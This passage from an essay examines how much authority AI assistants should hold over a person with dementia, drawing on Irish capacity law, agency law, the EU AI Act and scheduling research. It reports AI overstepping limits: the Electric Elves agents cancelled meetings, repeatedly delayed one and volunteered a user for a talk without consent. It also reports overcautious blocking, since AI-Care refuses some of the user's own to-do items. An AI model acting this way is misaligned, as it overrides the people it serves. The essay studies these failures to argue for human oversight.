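None of the studies above followed anyone for long enough to observe this, but it requires only a forgetful person and a helpful default. Human carers do it too. A care worker who has decided that Maria "isn't a joiner" will stop telling her about the club. Unlike a human carer, software is present every day and presents the result as data.

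A partial remedy is to keep some choices free of the model's influence. In a random one in ten cases, the assistant could tell Maria about the club and ask an open question before doing anything, and its developers could measure accuracy using only those answers. In the example, the measured accuracy would be about 60 percent rather than 90. The log should also record whether Maria raised the matter, answered a question or went along with what happened, because only the first two give much evidence of what she wants.

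### Does accuracy give authority?

Even if engineers solved these problems and built a model that was almost never wrong about Maria, its accuracy alone would not justify letting it act for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper about children's treatment, divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. A predictor can help answer the factual question but cannot justify the moral claim.

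Proponents of giving a predictor authority usually start from the premise that relatives are allowed to decide because they know what the patient would want. They argue that a program can predict this at least as well, so it should decide, or at least prevail when it and the relatives disagree. Funer and Hempeler report a similar proposal for an earlier "autonomy algorithm", which would have had priority over family members when a patient had no legally authorised surrogate.

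The weak point is the assumption that relatives decide because they predict accurately. They are wrong about a third of the time, and hospitals still turn to them. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that their figures undermine accuracy as a reason to rely on relatives, and called for research into whether the practice has other benefits. Its benefits could include that the patient may have chosen this person, and that a relative can be questioned, can change their mind and will have to live with the result. Relatives seem to see it this way too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. That should worry anyone who thinks the patient's wishes ought to govern. It doesn't show that the relatives are right, but it does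 show that a more accurate prediction would not settle who decides.

Funer and Hempeler's own objection is more fundamental. It draws on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose. Writing one is itself a choice, "an act of will", which an inferred preference is not. Similarly, a pollster who could predict Maria's vote with certainty would still have no right to cast it for her.

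Many of the published objections to preference predictors would apply even if the predictions were perfect. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, collected the arguments from 16 publications, half of them commentaries, and found more against than for. Supporters expect more accurate decisions, less strain on families and less wasted treatment. Some objections, such as bias in the training data, are partly about error, and better models might answer them. Greater accuracy would not answer objections about privacy, the family's role, or how a decision is reached, which people care about as well as the decision itself.

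People can choose a predictor for themselves, however. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues cite, 78.9 percent would want one used if an accident left them unable to decide. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who go further and name a chatbot as their health-care agent. It might be a companion chatbot the patient has used for years, or one that nobody has trained on the patient's values at all. The essay examines what this would do to consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for clearer law. An untrained chatbot would have no information about the patient, so any moral weight its appointment carried would come entirely from her decision to appoint it. People can also name a brother who barely knows them. Accuracy then matters for choosing between agents and for removing a bad one.

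Earp and colleagues accept much of this, and want the P4 to be optional, with humans responsible for the decision. An anonymous reviewer of their paper doubted that it would stay optional in practice, because families might feel obliged to use it and hospital staff might be distressed when they went against its answer. The concern is reasonable. A daughter who says "I don't think Mum would want that" will find it hard to argue against a figure of 87 percent on a screen, even if it comes from a test that had little to do with her mother.

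For Maria, who can usually answer, a prediction should mostly affect how the assistant asks. If the model gives a 95 percent chance that she will accept the clinic's new time, the assistant can keep the question short, but it still needs her agreement unless she has already told it to handle such changes. If she does something the model rated very unlikely, such as refusing a tablet she has taken every evening for years, the assistant has good reason to find out whether she is ill, confused or has changed her mind, but not to press her. If she can't answer, the assistant should show the human who decides the old letter, or the list of what she chose and when, before it offers a percentage.

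## Who can give an AI authority, change it and take it back

An assistant needs permission to act on Maria's choices, however well it predicts them, and only some people can give that permission. Being a close relative is not enough. In the Irish Farmers Journal article *Decision Support Service is vital for the farming sector*, Áine Flynn, the director of that service in Ireland, uses the term "next of kin myth" for the belief that it is. She says next of kin do not have, and never had, a role as legal decision-makers over someone's bank accounts or property transfers.

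Irish law grades the authority a person can hold over another adult's decisions. The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act became law in 2015 and came into force on 26 April 2023. It replaces wardship with several roles of increasing power. Under wardship, the courts treated a person as unable to make any decision.

### Three Irish roles

The Act assesses capacity separately for each decision. According to the Law Reform Commission's consolidated *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), people need to retain the relevant information only long enough to choose. Maria's decision about her check-up at breakfast could therefore be valid even if she forgot the conversation by lunch. Anyone who intervenes must do so only when necessary and for as short a time as practicable, and must give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. Hayes Solicitors'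 *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* describes this as a move away from best interests, although helpers must still act for the person's benefit.

A *decision-making assistant* has the least power. Any adult who thinks their capacity is in question, or soon may be, can appoint another adult in a written agreement. Like a Texas supporter, the assistant helps with a decision but may not make it. The assistant must also find out what the person wants and try to make sure others carry out the decision. The person notifies the director of the Decision Support Service about the agreement, and either side can end it at any time.

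A *co-decision-maker* makes decisions jointly with the person and must be a relative or friend whom the person has known long enough to trust. Both sign an agreement in front of two witnesses and notify the person's spouse, adult children and any existing supporters, who can object. They must also explain why an assistant would not be enough, and supply two character references and a statement from a doctor or another approved professional. The agreement takes effect only when the director registers it. A co-decision-maker is unpaid and reports every year. The director reviews the agreement around its first anniversary and then at least every three years.

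A *decision-making representative* decides for someone who cannot make a decision even with a co-decision-maker. Only a court can appoint one. Lavelle Partners' *Decision Making Representation Orders* explains that applicants must first get a capacity report from the person's doctor and notify certain relatives. The representative may be someone the person knows or a professional from an official panel, but can make only the types of decisions listed in the court order, according to the Legal Aid Board's *Assisted decision making and discharge from wardship*. Representatives report to the director, and the court can review its finding on capacity.

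The Act bars some people from becoming assistants or co-decision-makers, including anyone who has been convicted of an offence against the person they would help or is under a domestic violence order concerning that person. People who are bankrupt or have been convicted of fraud may help only with personal welfare. Owners and employees of the care home where the person lives are also ineligible unless they are close family. The reasoning behind this rule also applies to an AI company whose system manages someone's day, because the company too would gain influence over the decisions of a person who depends on its service.

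Anyone can complain about an assistant or co-decision-maker to the director, who can take the matter to court. Forcing someone to make, change or end an assistance agreement carries up to five years in prison.

The Irish Supreme Court first considered the Act in 2026, in a case about a young woman whom the judge called Ava. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026), a High Court judge had appointed a representative from the panel, although Ava's half-sister wanted to be her representative for personal welfare decisions. The half-sister objected that the order covered Ava's welfare and property without identifying individual decisions. She also objected that Ava's solicitor had taken instructions only from the official managing Ava's affairs, despite some evidence that Ava wanted something different.

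The Supreme Court held that Ava did not need a separate lawyer, but that the official had to make sure, as far as possible, that the court heard what she wanted. It found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles, and the application will be heard again, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*. A family deciding how much authority to give an assistant could follow the same two principles by listing the specific decisions and recording the person's view of each.

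### Few people choose the middle

By the end of January 2026, the Decision Support Service had recorded 202 assistance agreements, 185 co-decision-making agreements and 2,014 court orders appointing representatives, according to Hayes Solicitors. The court orders outnumbered the two lighter kinds of agreement combined by about five to one. The service had also registered 5,422 enduring powers of attorney, the Irish form of a durable power.

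Former wards show a similar pattern. Of the 326 adults who had left wardship by then, 35 left with full capacity, 31 with a co-decision-maker and 260 with a representative. Another 1,472 were still wards three months before the legal deadline for reviewing them all. Parliament has since passed the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026), which lets the court extend that deadline in individual cases.

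These figures do not measure how many people could decide with help. Relatives can explain a letter or a bill without signing anything, and courts had already judged the former wards incapable under the old law. Hayes Solicitors suspect that few people know about the lighter arrangements.

For co-decision-making, another possible explanation is that the concept is new and challenging and its capacity test is complex (O'Keeffe, 2025, *Co-decision-making in the assisted decision-making (Capacity) Act 2015*). O'Keeffe, a geriatrician in Galway, suggests that assessors think in terms of "partial capacity" and the minimum that joint decision-making requires. The professional who supports an application must state that the person can understand the agreement, needs help with the decisions it covers, and can make them with this co-decision-maker's help. Someone who is slightly too able or slightly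 too impaired doesn't qualify, and a person with dementia may qualify for only a year or two. O'Keeffe still thinks everyone involved has a responsibility to make the role workable.

The Irish government intends to keep representatives. In August 2026 it told the UN that it would retain substitute decision-making where "necessary", The Irish Times reports in *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

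### The Irish roles beside the five levels

The Irish roles match the five levels of authority only roughly, because the roles differ in who makes the decision and the levels differ in how much a system does before a human agrees.

| Irish role | Who decides | Nearest level | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The person | 1 or 2, and 3 when sending her answer | The assistant must try to get her decision carried out; a system that only reminds or advises does not |
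| Co-decision-maker | Both together | 3 | Level 3 needs one yes, from anyone with authority; a joint decision needs two particular people |
| No equivalent | – | 4 | None of the roles treats the person's silence as agreement |
| Representative | The representative, within a court order | 5 | A system at level 5 may be following the person's own instructions; a representative decides because she cannot |
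| Attorney under an enduring power | The attorney, after the person loses capacity | 5 | A system can work at level 5 while the person is fully able |

A family cannot choose the level of authority from the role alone. A representative could use an assistant that only gives reminders, and a fully able woman could let one run her whole calendar.

Co-decision-making looks most like level 3, because both involve two parties and an agreement. Suppose Maria lived in Ireland and had registered her friend as co-decision-maker for her healthcare. When the clinic asks to move the check-up to Thursday, the friend has to explain the request, discuss the alternatives and find out what Maria wants. If Maria prefers to keep Monday, the friend must go along with it unless serious harm to Maria or someone else is reasonably foreseeable. The Act makes the decision void if either of them makes it alone.

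At level 3, the assistant proposes Thursday and Maria says yes or no. If she prefers a different option, the software is not required to pursue it. Developers could add that requirement, but they could not supply the friend's judgment. The friend knows Maria and might notice that she has confused the check-up with an eye test. When Maria approves a machine's proposal, the only human judgment is her own, and the wording of the proposal may have influenced it. The friend also has to report to a public official who can seek to have the friend removed.

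If Maria did have this agreement, the assistant would need a yes from both her and her friend before it answered the clinic.

### An assistant is not an agent in law

Companies call many of these products "agents", but lawyers use the word more narrowly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for somebody else, the *principal*, under the principal's control. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So when Maria tells her AI assistant to book a taxi, the booking is legally hers, as if she had rung the company herself.

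This works well while Maria can give instructions. A human agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal loses capacity, unless a document made that authority durable. Under the Restatement, the authority ends once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A neighbour who paid Maria's bills informally would then have to stop. Software has no legal authority of its own to lose, so this rule does not stop it. If Maria let it book taxis up to a price limit, it will keep booking them until somebody changes the setting.

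After that, the assistant should act for whoever can lawfully make the decision. If the daughter's power of attorney covers transport and is in effect, she becomes responsible for the taxi bookings. If it covers only money, she has no power over whom Maria sees, so she can't give that power to the assistant. Where nobody has authority, the assistant could continue harmless arrangements that Maria made while she was able. It should not begin anything new, except to remind her and to tell a named person that a decision is waiting.

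An agent generally cannot hand their discretion to somebody else without the principal's permission. Under the US Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law, the document must expressly say that the agent may let another person use the authority. Software is not a person, so this wording doesn't cover the assistant, but the reason for the rule still applies, because Maria chose her daughter for her judgment. The daughter can tell the assistant to book taxis to the clinic for up to $30, because she has made the decision and the software carries it out. Telling it to block anyone who seems a bad influence would leave the judgment to the software. One practical test is whether she could say beforehand what the assistant would do in an ordinary case.

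### Who answers for mistakes

Liability depends on what went wrong. An attorney who sets careless limits or never checks the log may breach her duties to Maria. In Ireland, attorneys must keep accounts and report to the Decision Support Service, so she could not simply blame the software. The manufacturer may be liable for a defect. The EU's revised product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, which would help if a faulty dispenser released a double dose but would do little if the assistant caused Maria to lose a friend.

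Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, an article from April 2026, proposes holding the company that deploys an AI system to some of a trustee's duties. Earlier scholars wanted to impose such duties on digital platforms, but Marks thinks this failed because platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation and the vulnerability that comes from trust. AI advisers and companions often have all of these. Whether the duties apply would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself and how people actually rely on it. There would be three:

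- *Loyalty* would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting someone's emotional reliance on the system.
- *Care* would require competence suited to what the company built the system to do.
- *Confidentiality* would prevent the company from selling or disclosing what the person told it without authorisation.

Companies could not escape these duties through standard terms of service, and Marks argues that courts could start applying them without new legislation.

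The proposal works well for Maria's assistant when the company's interests conflict with hers, for example when the company earns a commission on each taxi. It is less helpful when the conflict is within the family. The daughter may pay for the subscription and control the settings, while Maria relies on the assistant. On Marks's account, Maria's trust creates the duty of loyalty, so the duty should be owed to her. But a company that refused the daughter's instructions would have to decide whether she had legal authority to give them, and many companies would probably rather do what the paying customer says.

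Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if the company did not intend this. An assistant that sold Maria expensive subscriptions whenever she was confused could violate the ban, but one that nudged her towards convenient appointments probably would not, because the harm would be too small.

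The AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them automatically, and override or stop them. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An AI pill dispenser would come under these rules if it were a medical device that needed outside certification, but a home calendar or call screener generally would not. The duties on users don't cover private, non-professional use, so they would apply to a home-care company but not to Maria's daughter.

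Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the rules may take effect later than the 2024 text provides.

### Raising, lowering and ending a level

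Maria can most easily decide how much authority to give an assistant while her dementia is still mild. She might say that it should book her taxis once she can no longer manage them, and that it must never block her friend without asking somebody she names. Such instructions are more reliable if she has tried the arrangement first, because after a month with an assistant at level 4, for example, she would know what she is agreeing to. Her early consent can be relied on once she is no longer able to consent, but in everyday matters it should not override a refusal she can still express.

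Raising an AI's level of authority should take more effort than lowering it. Irish applicants for co-decision-making must explain why a less intrusive arrangement would not be enough. A family could likewise write a sentence or two explaining why a lower level would not be enough before letting an assistant act alone. The note should name the permitted actions, the person who authorised them and the date the permission expires.

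The Irish timetable is too slow for software. After its first review, a co-decision-making agreement can run for three years before the next, and the parties normally cannot register a change within six months of registration. In three years, Maria's abilities could change greatly and the company could replace the model inside her assistant several times. Three months would be a more sensible limit for level 4 or 5 on anything consequential, with an earlier review after a hospital stay or a major software update. When permission expires, the assistant should return to asking before it acts. It should warn a named person well in advance, so that an overlooked date does not suddenly stop Maria's pills.

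The Irish Act requires anyone intervening for a person who lacks capacity to consider how likely that capacity is to return and how urgent the matter is. If Maria can't follow the clinic's question at nine in the evening and the clinic wants an answer by Friday, the assistant should ask her again at breakfast rather than be given a higher level of authority.

An assistant's settings should also allow its authority to be reduced if the person's capacity improves, as Block and Roberts found it did in thousands of nursing home residents. In Ireland, co-decision-makers must tell the director if the person's capacity improves as well as if it deteriorates, and some people with a representative can move to a co-decision-maker.

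Taking authority back is harder when others doubt the person's capacity. Under the text published by the Law Reform Commission, Maria could end an assistance agreement at any time. To end a registered co-decision-making agreement, she would need a statement from a doctor or another approved professional that she had the capacity to do so, while her co-decision-maker could leave without one. This requirement protects her from a swindler who talks her into dismissing a loyal friend, but it also makes it harder for her to leave a co-decision-maker she no longer wants.

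There is much less reason for this obstacle when Maria is dismissing a machine, because an assistant can resume tomorrow, while a human supporter hurt by a hasty dismissal may refuse to come back. If Maria says "stop booking my taxis", the assistant should stop immediately, even if others doubt her capacity, and should not try to change her mind. If stopping could harm her, it should also tell a named human, who can find out whether she wants a pause, a different arrangement or no assistant. Her daughter should not be able to restore the old level of authority silently, because restoring it against Maria's wishes is an override and needs the same legal authority and reasons as any other override.

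### Should the assistant judge Maria's capacity?

An assistant that talks to Maria every day would have plenty of evidence about what she understands, and language models can already produce plausible opinions on capacity. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a Turkish medical board on 234 adults referred by courts between 2018 and 2024. Nearly half had dementia. For each person, specialists wrote an anonymized summary of the diagnoses, examination findings and available test scores, leaving out the board's conclusion. The models received this summary and the relevant law, and had to choose one legal outcome.

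Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the board in 86.3 percent of cases, ChatGPT-5.2 in 82.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 79.5 percent. But a program that always recommended full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8 percent. The models did worst on the 27 people for whom the board chose a milder category, guardianship that a person may request because of age, disability or serious illness. ChatGPT and Gemini each matched the board on eight of them and Claude on six. For the others, the models most often recommended full guardianship.

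Part of this failure came from the design of the test. The law makes the person's own request essential to that category, but the summaries did not say whether the person had made one, because the court records did not consistently show it. Aydogan and colleagues blame both this omission and the models' tendency to give more weight to diagnoses and impairments than to remaining abilities. When they repeated the test a month later, the models gave the same answer 94 to 97 percent of the time, so the models would probably repeat their mistakes. Newer models may do better, but they would still need a record of the person's request to take it into account.

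A household assistant would instead have to judge whether Maria understands this particular choice now. Even an accurate checker would raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maria can make 95 of every 100 everyday decisions and that the checker is right 90 percent of the time, both when she can decide and when she can't. It would correctly flag four or five decisions and wrongly flag nine or ten, so about two in three of its warnings would be mistaken. These mistakes do little harm if a warning only leads the assistant to explain again, but if a warning lets the assistant decide for her, she loses nine or ten decisions that she could have made herself.

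Letting the AI assistant judge whether Maria can decide creates a conflict of interest. If it finds that she can't, it gains authority, and its maker may gain a customer who never says no. Greater accuracy would not remove this conflict. Irish law guards against a similar one when a person appoints a human assistant. The director can require the person to confirm that they have read and understood what the appointment means, or that somebody other than the proposed assistant has explained it.

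If Maria can't repeat what is about to change, the AI assistant should still wait, explain again or ask a human for help. It can also tell the person assessing her capacity that she asked about the check-up five times on Tuesday and answered clearly on Wednesday, as long as it reports her good days as fully as her bad ones. If it doubts her capacity, it may do less on its own, but only a human with no stake in the result should be able to make a finding of incapacity that gives it more power.

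## Schedule: reminders, bookings and the shape of the day

Maria's calendar determines when she eats, goes out, sees people and goes to bed, and an assistant can reshape all of that through small changes that nobody would object to individually. The calendar still looks like the safest thing to hand to an assistant, because Maria can usually change a wrong entry back. Each of the five levels of authority requires the assistant to know more than the level below it.

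### Reminders that people follow

At level 1, the assistant shows today's plan and announces what is due. It needs an accurate calendar and some sign that Maria is in the room and awake. It fails if nobody has updated the calendar, if she is running a tap and doesn't hear, or if it announces lunch an hour after she has eaten and she eats again.

Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome for nine months as she used an Amazon Echo speaker at home. In most months she and the speaker had 600 to 850 exchanges, most commonly about music. The speaker also reminded her by name to take her medicine, put on her glasses before leaving home or go to the bathroom. She followed 1,280 of 1,350 such reminders, about 95 percent, and took her medicine after all 270 medication reminders. Some reminders came at fixed times and others varied from day to day, which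 Senette thinks helped hold her attention.

When a caregiver did the reminding, the woman had taken her medicine only about half the time. That figure is an estimate, while the later ones come from nine months of observation. Senette also acknowledges that long access to the home may have introduced bias. The woman was also fond of the device, which she called "my Alexa" and wished good night, and she worried that relatives who used it would change its preferences. Someone who finds reminders irritating might ignore most of them.

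The result also shows that level 1 can strongly influence what a person does. If someone follows a prompt 95 percent of the time, it determines what she does almost as reliably as if the system had acted itself. If a relative added a "time for bed" reminder at nine o'clock, the system would still only be reminding her. Maria should therefore be able to delete a reminder as easily as her daughter can add one.

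The speaker was worse at following spoken commands. The woman didn't use the word "notification" in everyday speech, so the commands that required it often failed, and the speaker sometimes couldn't detect "stop" over the loud music she liked. She gradually learned which phrases worked, and the share of commands she had to repeat after a failure fell from about 20 percent to under 10. Maria's memory is getting worse, so she may not be able to adapt this way. Her assistant should accept any reasonable wording of "stop", and a large physical button would help when it can't pick up her voice.

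At level 2, the assistant suggests changes, such as an earlier bus. To do this, it must know the reason for an entry as well as its time, how long Maria takes to get ready, and what tires her. It can fail by losing track of the conversation. The woman in Senette's study would ask what was on television that evening and then why a certain programme wasn't listed, and the speaker often treated the second question as unrelated to the first. Newer assistants built on large language models handle such follow-up questions much better, but they can still give advice that improves only what they can measure. For example, an assistant might suggest combining the hairdresser and the chemist in one trip to save a taxi fare, even though Maria may like having two reasons to leave the house.

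### Changing an entry on request

At level 3, the assistant changes the calendar after Maria says yes, so it has to know exactly which entry she means and what she wants done with it. AI-Care, the assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease, reads out a numbered list if "move my appointment" could refer to several entries, and waits for her to pick one. If she says Tuesday and then Wednesday, it points out the conflict. If she changes the subject halfway through, it saves the unfinished request and returns to it later with a question. It sets no strict time limit for an answer.

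Yadav and colleagues built these steps as fixed procedures, so the language model can't improvise a change to the calendar. But when someone asks to modify an entry, the software uses keywords to determine whether to update or delete it, and a request like "I can't do lunch on Thursday" could mean either. AI-Care reports the change only afterwards, so Maria would have to notice the mistake and remember the original entry. Asking one more question before every deletion would be safer.

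AI-Care's reliance on caregiver-verified records also affects everyday errands. The system makes no treatment decisions, but it checks requests against the stored list of allergies and can override the user by refusing a to-do item that conflicts with it. If the list says that Maria is allergic to peanuts, she might be unable to add peanuts to her errands, even for a visitor.

Four women tried AI-Care after using its underlying caregiving platform for four weeks. On scales from one to five, they rated the assistant 4 for trustworthiness, 4.5 for both competence and likability, and 3 for how human it seemed. Yadav and colleagues report that the women could complete the assigned tasks, but the ratings don't measure how often the assistant misunderstood them or how much help they needed. A planned comparison with the platform's ordinary menus would measure completion times, errors and assistance.

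### The agents that cancelled meetings

AI-Care can wait because a to-do list rarely holds up anyone else. A meeting or an appointment involves other people, so at level 4 the assistant must also estimate how long Maria will take to answer, how much trouble the delay will cause everyone, and how bad a wrong guess would be. Researchers at the University of Southern California found this hard when they let software agents manage their working days. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the project, Electric Elves. Each person had an agent that tracked their location, rescheduled meetings if they were running late, offered them as speakers and ordered lunch.

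In the first version, the agent recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and asked its user what to do. It also asked whether it should decide such cases alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for acting and another for when to ask. If the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues gathered in the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which the agent acted alone. This is close to level 4, and in round-the-clock use it led to serious mistakes:

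- Tambe's agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
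- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and acted when he didn't answer in time.

The time limit solved the problem of waiting by handing the decision to the party less able to make it.

### Ask, wait, then act

The replacement planned a whole sequence in advance. An agent could ask the user, wait for a while, buy time by postponing the meeting, ask again, and only then decide by itself. Scerri and colleagues compared such sequences by their expected value. For the plan "ask, and decide alone if there is no answer by time *T*", it is:

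*expected value* = sum over all times *t* up to *T* of *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(user) − *W*(*t*)] + *P*(no answer by *T*) × [*Q*(agent) − *W*(*T*)]

*P*(*t*) is the chance that the answer comes at time *t*. *Q* is the expected quality of a decision, which falls if mistakes are likely or serious, and *W* is the harm done by keeping everyone waiting until then. (Because time is continuous, the sum is strictly an integral.) Postponing the meeting does some harm too, but it reduces the harm done by the waiting that follows.

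Suppose a researcher is away from the office when a meeting is due to start. The Elves' users took an hour on average to answer on a handheld device, compared with five minutes at their desks. The other numbers in this example are invented. Her own decision is worth 10 points and the agent's guess is worth 4. Each minute her colleagues wait subtracts half a point. Postponing the meeting by an hour subtracts 2 points, but nobody has to wait in the room. She is equally likely to answer at any moment.

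| Plan | Chance that she decides | Value of the decision | Cost of waiting or postponing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 100% | 10.0 | 30.0 | −20.0 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 8% | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Postpone by an hour, ask, then decide | 63% | 7.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

The five-minute limit does worse than not asking, because it makes people wait for an answer that probably won't come. Postponing does best, but if the meeting filled a lecture theatre and the penalty for postponing it were 6 points, that plan would score only 1.8, and the agent should decide alone. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that no single plan was best in every situation.

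Their agents used a *Markov decision process*, a method for working out the best action in each of many possible situations, to choose among plans as circumstances changed. Each meeting had about 2,800 possible situations. The agents could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. Users could also add their own rules. Some users banned moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required the agent to ask them in certain circumstances.

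Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without being told to. None of the four kinds of mistake recurred after the replacement. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that planning ahead worked better than a fixed time limit, although the people who built the system also judged it.

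Users of the agents felt they had less privacy when a web page showed where they were, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. In USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), Tambe expected similar systems to be on the market soon. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reviews what went wrong, including problems with privacy and office social norms.

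The agents also decided when to stop taking offers to speak at research meetings and choose a presenter. Conditions hardly varied from week to week, so the researchers could replace the elaborate planner with three lines of code and get nearly the same results on records of past decisions. Much of Maria's week is just as regular, so a short rule might work there too, and she and her daughter could read and question it far more easily than a table of 2,800 situations.

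### When the person answers slowly

The Elves' model has a drawback that matters more for Maria than for a researcher. In Scerri and colleagues' experiments, the agent asked in fewer situations as the expected response time rose, and eventually took over completely. For a large meeting where the user was away from the department and would be only a passive participant, asking first scored no better than deciding alone.

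This makes sense for a busy professional who can overrule the agent later. But Maria may answer slowly because she has dementia, so the same calculation would take decisions away from her because of her disability. The model also maximises value to the whole group. If her assistant counted the clinic's convenience too, she could lose an afternoon because her answer was delaying someone else's schedule. The model also assumes that any answer the user gives is correct, so it includes no check that she understood the question.

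The mathematics doesn't require this outcome. Scerri and colleagues also showed that an agent that has handed a decision to someone should leave it with them indefinitely if the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays the same. Many of Maria's decisions meet these conditions for days or weeks. For example, nobody suffers if she takes until Saturday to choose a time for next month's haircut. A designer could also give some weight to Maria's making the decision herself, which the Elves' model values only to the extent that her decision would be better than the agent's.

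At level 5, the assistant rearranges the day within limits and reports afterwards. It therefore has to know about things the calendar leaves out, such as a neighbour who always drops in on Wednesdays. It typically fails when small changes add up. The agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times moved it only five minutes at a time, and each change followed its rule. An assistant allowed to move any flexible entry by a day could postpone Maria's walk whenever rain was forecast, until she stopped going out. Limits on each change can't prevent this, so level 5 also needs a limit on how often the assistant may move the same entry, like the one the later Elves had. A weekly summary comparing what Maria planned with what she did would help her and her friend spot the pattern.

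### A bedtime, and eight conditions for enforcing it

American law has a test for restrictions on a person's day, written with care staff in mind. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for services that help people avoid living in an institution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid Home and Community-Based Settings Final Rule*, the federal government issued standards in January 2014 for the places where people receive these services, and states must meet them to get federal money. eCFR's *Home and Community-Based Services*, which gives the current text, requires these places to support, and "not regiment", people's independence in choosing their daily activities.

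Stronger protections apply where the provider owns or controls the home. Residents must have the freedom and support to control their own schedules and activities, and access to food at any time. The same rule protects visits. The State of Oregon's *Freedom & Support to Control Own Schedules and Activities* (2017), a two-page fact sheet, explains the right to control schedules and activities to residents.

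A provider can restrict a resident's control over her schedule only if her written service plan documents eight things. For example, if Maria lived in a provider-owned home covered by the rule and its AI system turned off her television and lights at ten every night, her plan would have to document all eight.

| The plan must include | What this would mean for the bedtime |
|---|---|
| A specific, individual, assessed need | Evidence about Maria, such as falls after late nights. A staff shift that ends at ten is not her need |
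| Positive supports used beforehand | A record of efforts such as a calmer evening or an earlier start to her film |
| Less intrusive methods that staff tried without success | Proof that a reminder or better lighting in the corridor didn't solve the problem |
| A clear description of the restriction, in direct proportion to the need | If she falls on the way to the bathroom, a lit path fits the need better than a dark television |
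| Regular collection and review of data on whether it works | A count of falls. The share of nights she was in bed by ten measures only obedience |
| Time limits for reviewing whether it is still necessary | A date by which someone must justify the bedtime again or end it |
| Her informed consent | Her agreement, after someone has explained what will happen and that she may refuse |
| An assurance that it will cause no harm | A check that sudden darkness won't frighten her or make her fall |

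A standard bedtime for the whole building would fail the first condition. So would a bedtime that the system worked out from Maria's habits, since usually going to bed at ten doesn't mean she needs to. Software could easily meet the fifth condition, but sensors that record her falls would also record everything else she does at night. The third condition is the most useful for a graded system because it requires the provider to try level 1 before anything stronger.

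Consent is the weakest point. The rule sets out the eight conditions twice. In its provisions on service plans, "individual" includes a person's authorised representative, so a representative might be able to consent for Maria. The provisions on provider-owned homes also require consent, but that definition doesn't apply to them. Even if Maria herself agreed to the bedtime in March, turning off the television one night in April when she wanted to see the end of a film would still be an override. The system should leave it on, and staff should ask her the next day whether she still agrees to the arrangement.

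The rule gives her a way to object. Outside managed care, which has separate procedures, states must let people complain orally or in writing, and whoever decides the complaint must not have been involved in earlier decisions about it. Her service plan must also be reviewed at least once a year, and sooner if she asks. In Maria's own house, the conditions for provider-owned homes would not bind her daughter, but a family can still use them as a checklist before letting an assistant enforce a bedtime, a mealtime or a curfew.

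### Maria's check-up

On a Tuesday evening, the clinic asks to move Maria's check-up from Monday to Thursday of the following week and requests an answer by Friday. Nothing is written in her calendar for that Thursday afternoon, but the new time may still not suit her. Her friend may be coming round, or Maria may have chosen Monday because a neighbour can drive her that day.

If Maria has already told the assistant to handle changes like this one, and Thursday is within the limits she set, it may accept the change and then tell her. Otherwise it needs her approval, and it should first ask the clinic to hold both times until Friday. The hold doesn't commit her to either time, and it lets the assistant wait for her answer with little harm, as postponing a meeting did for the Elves.

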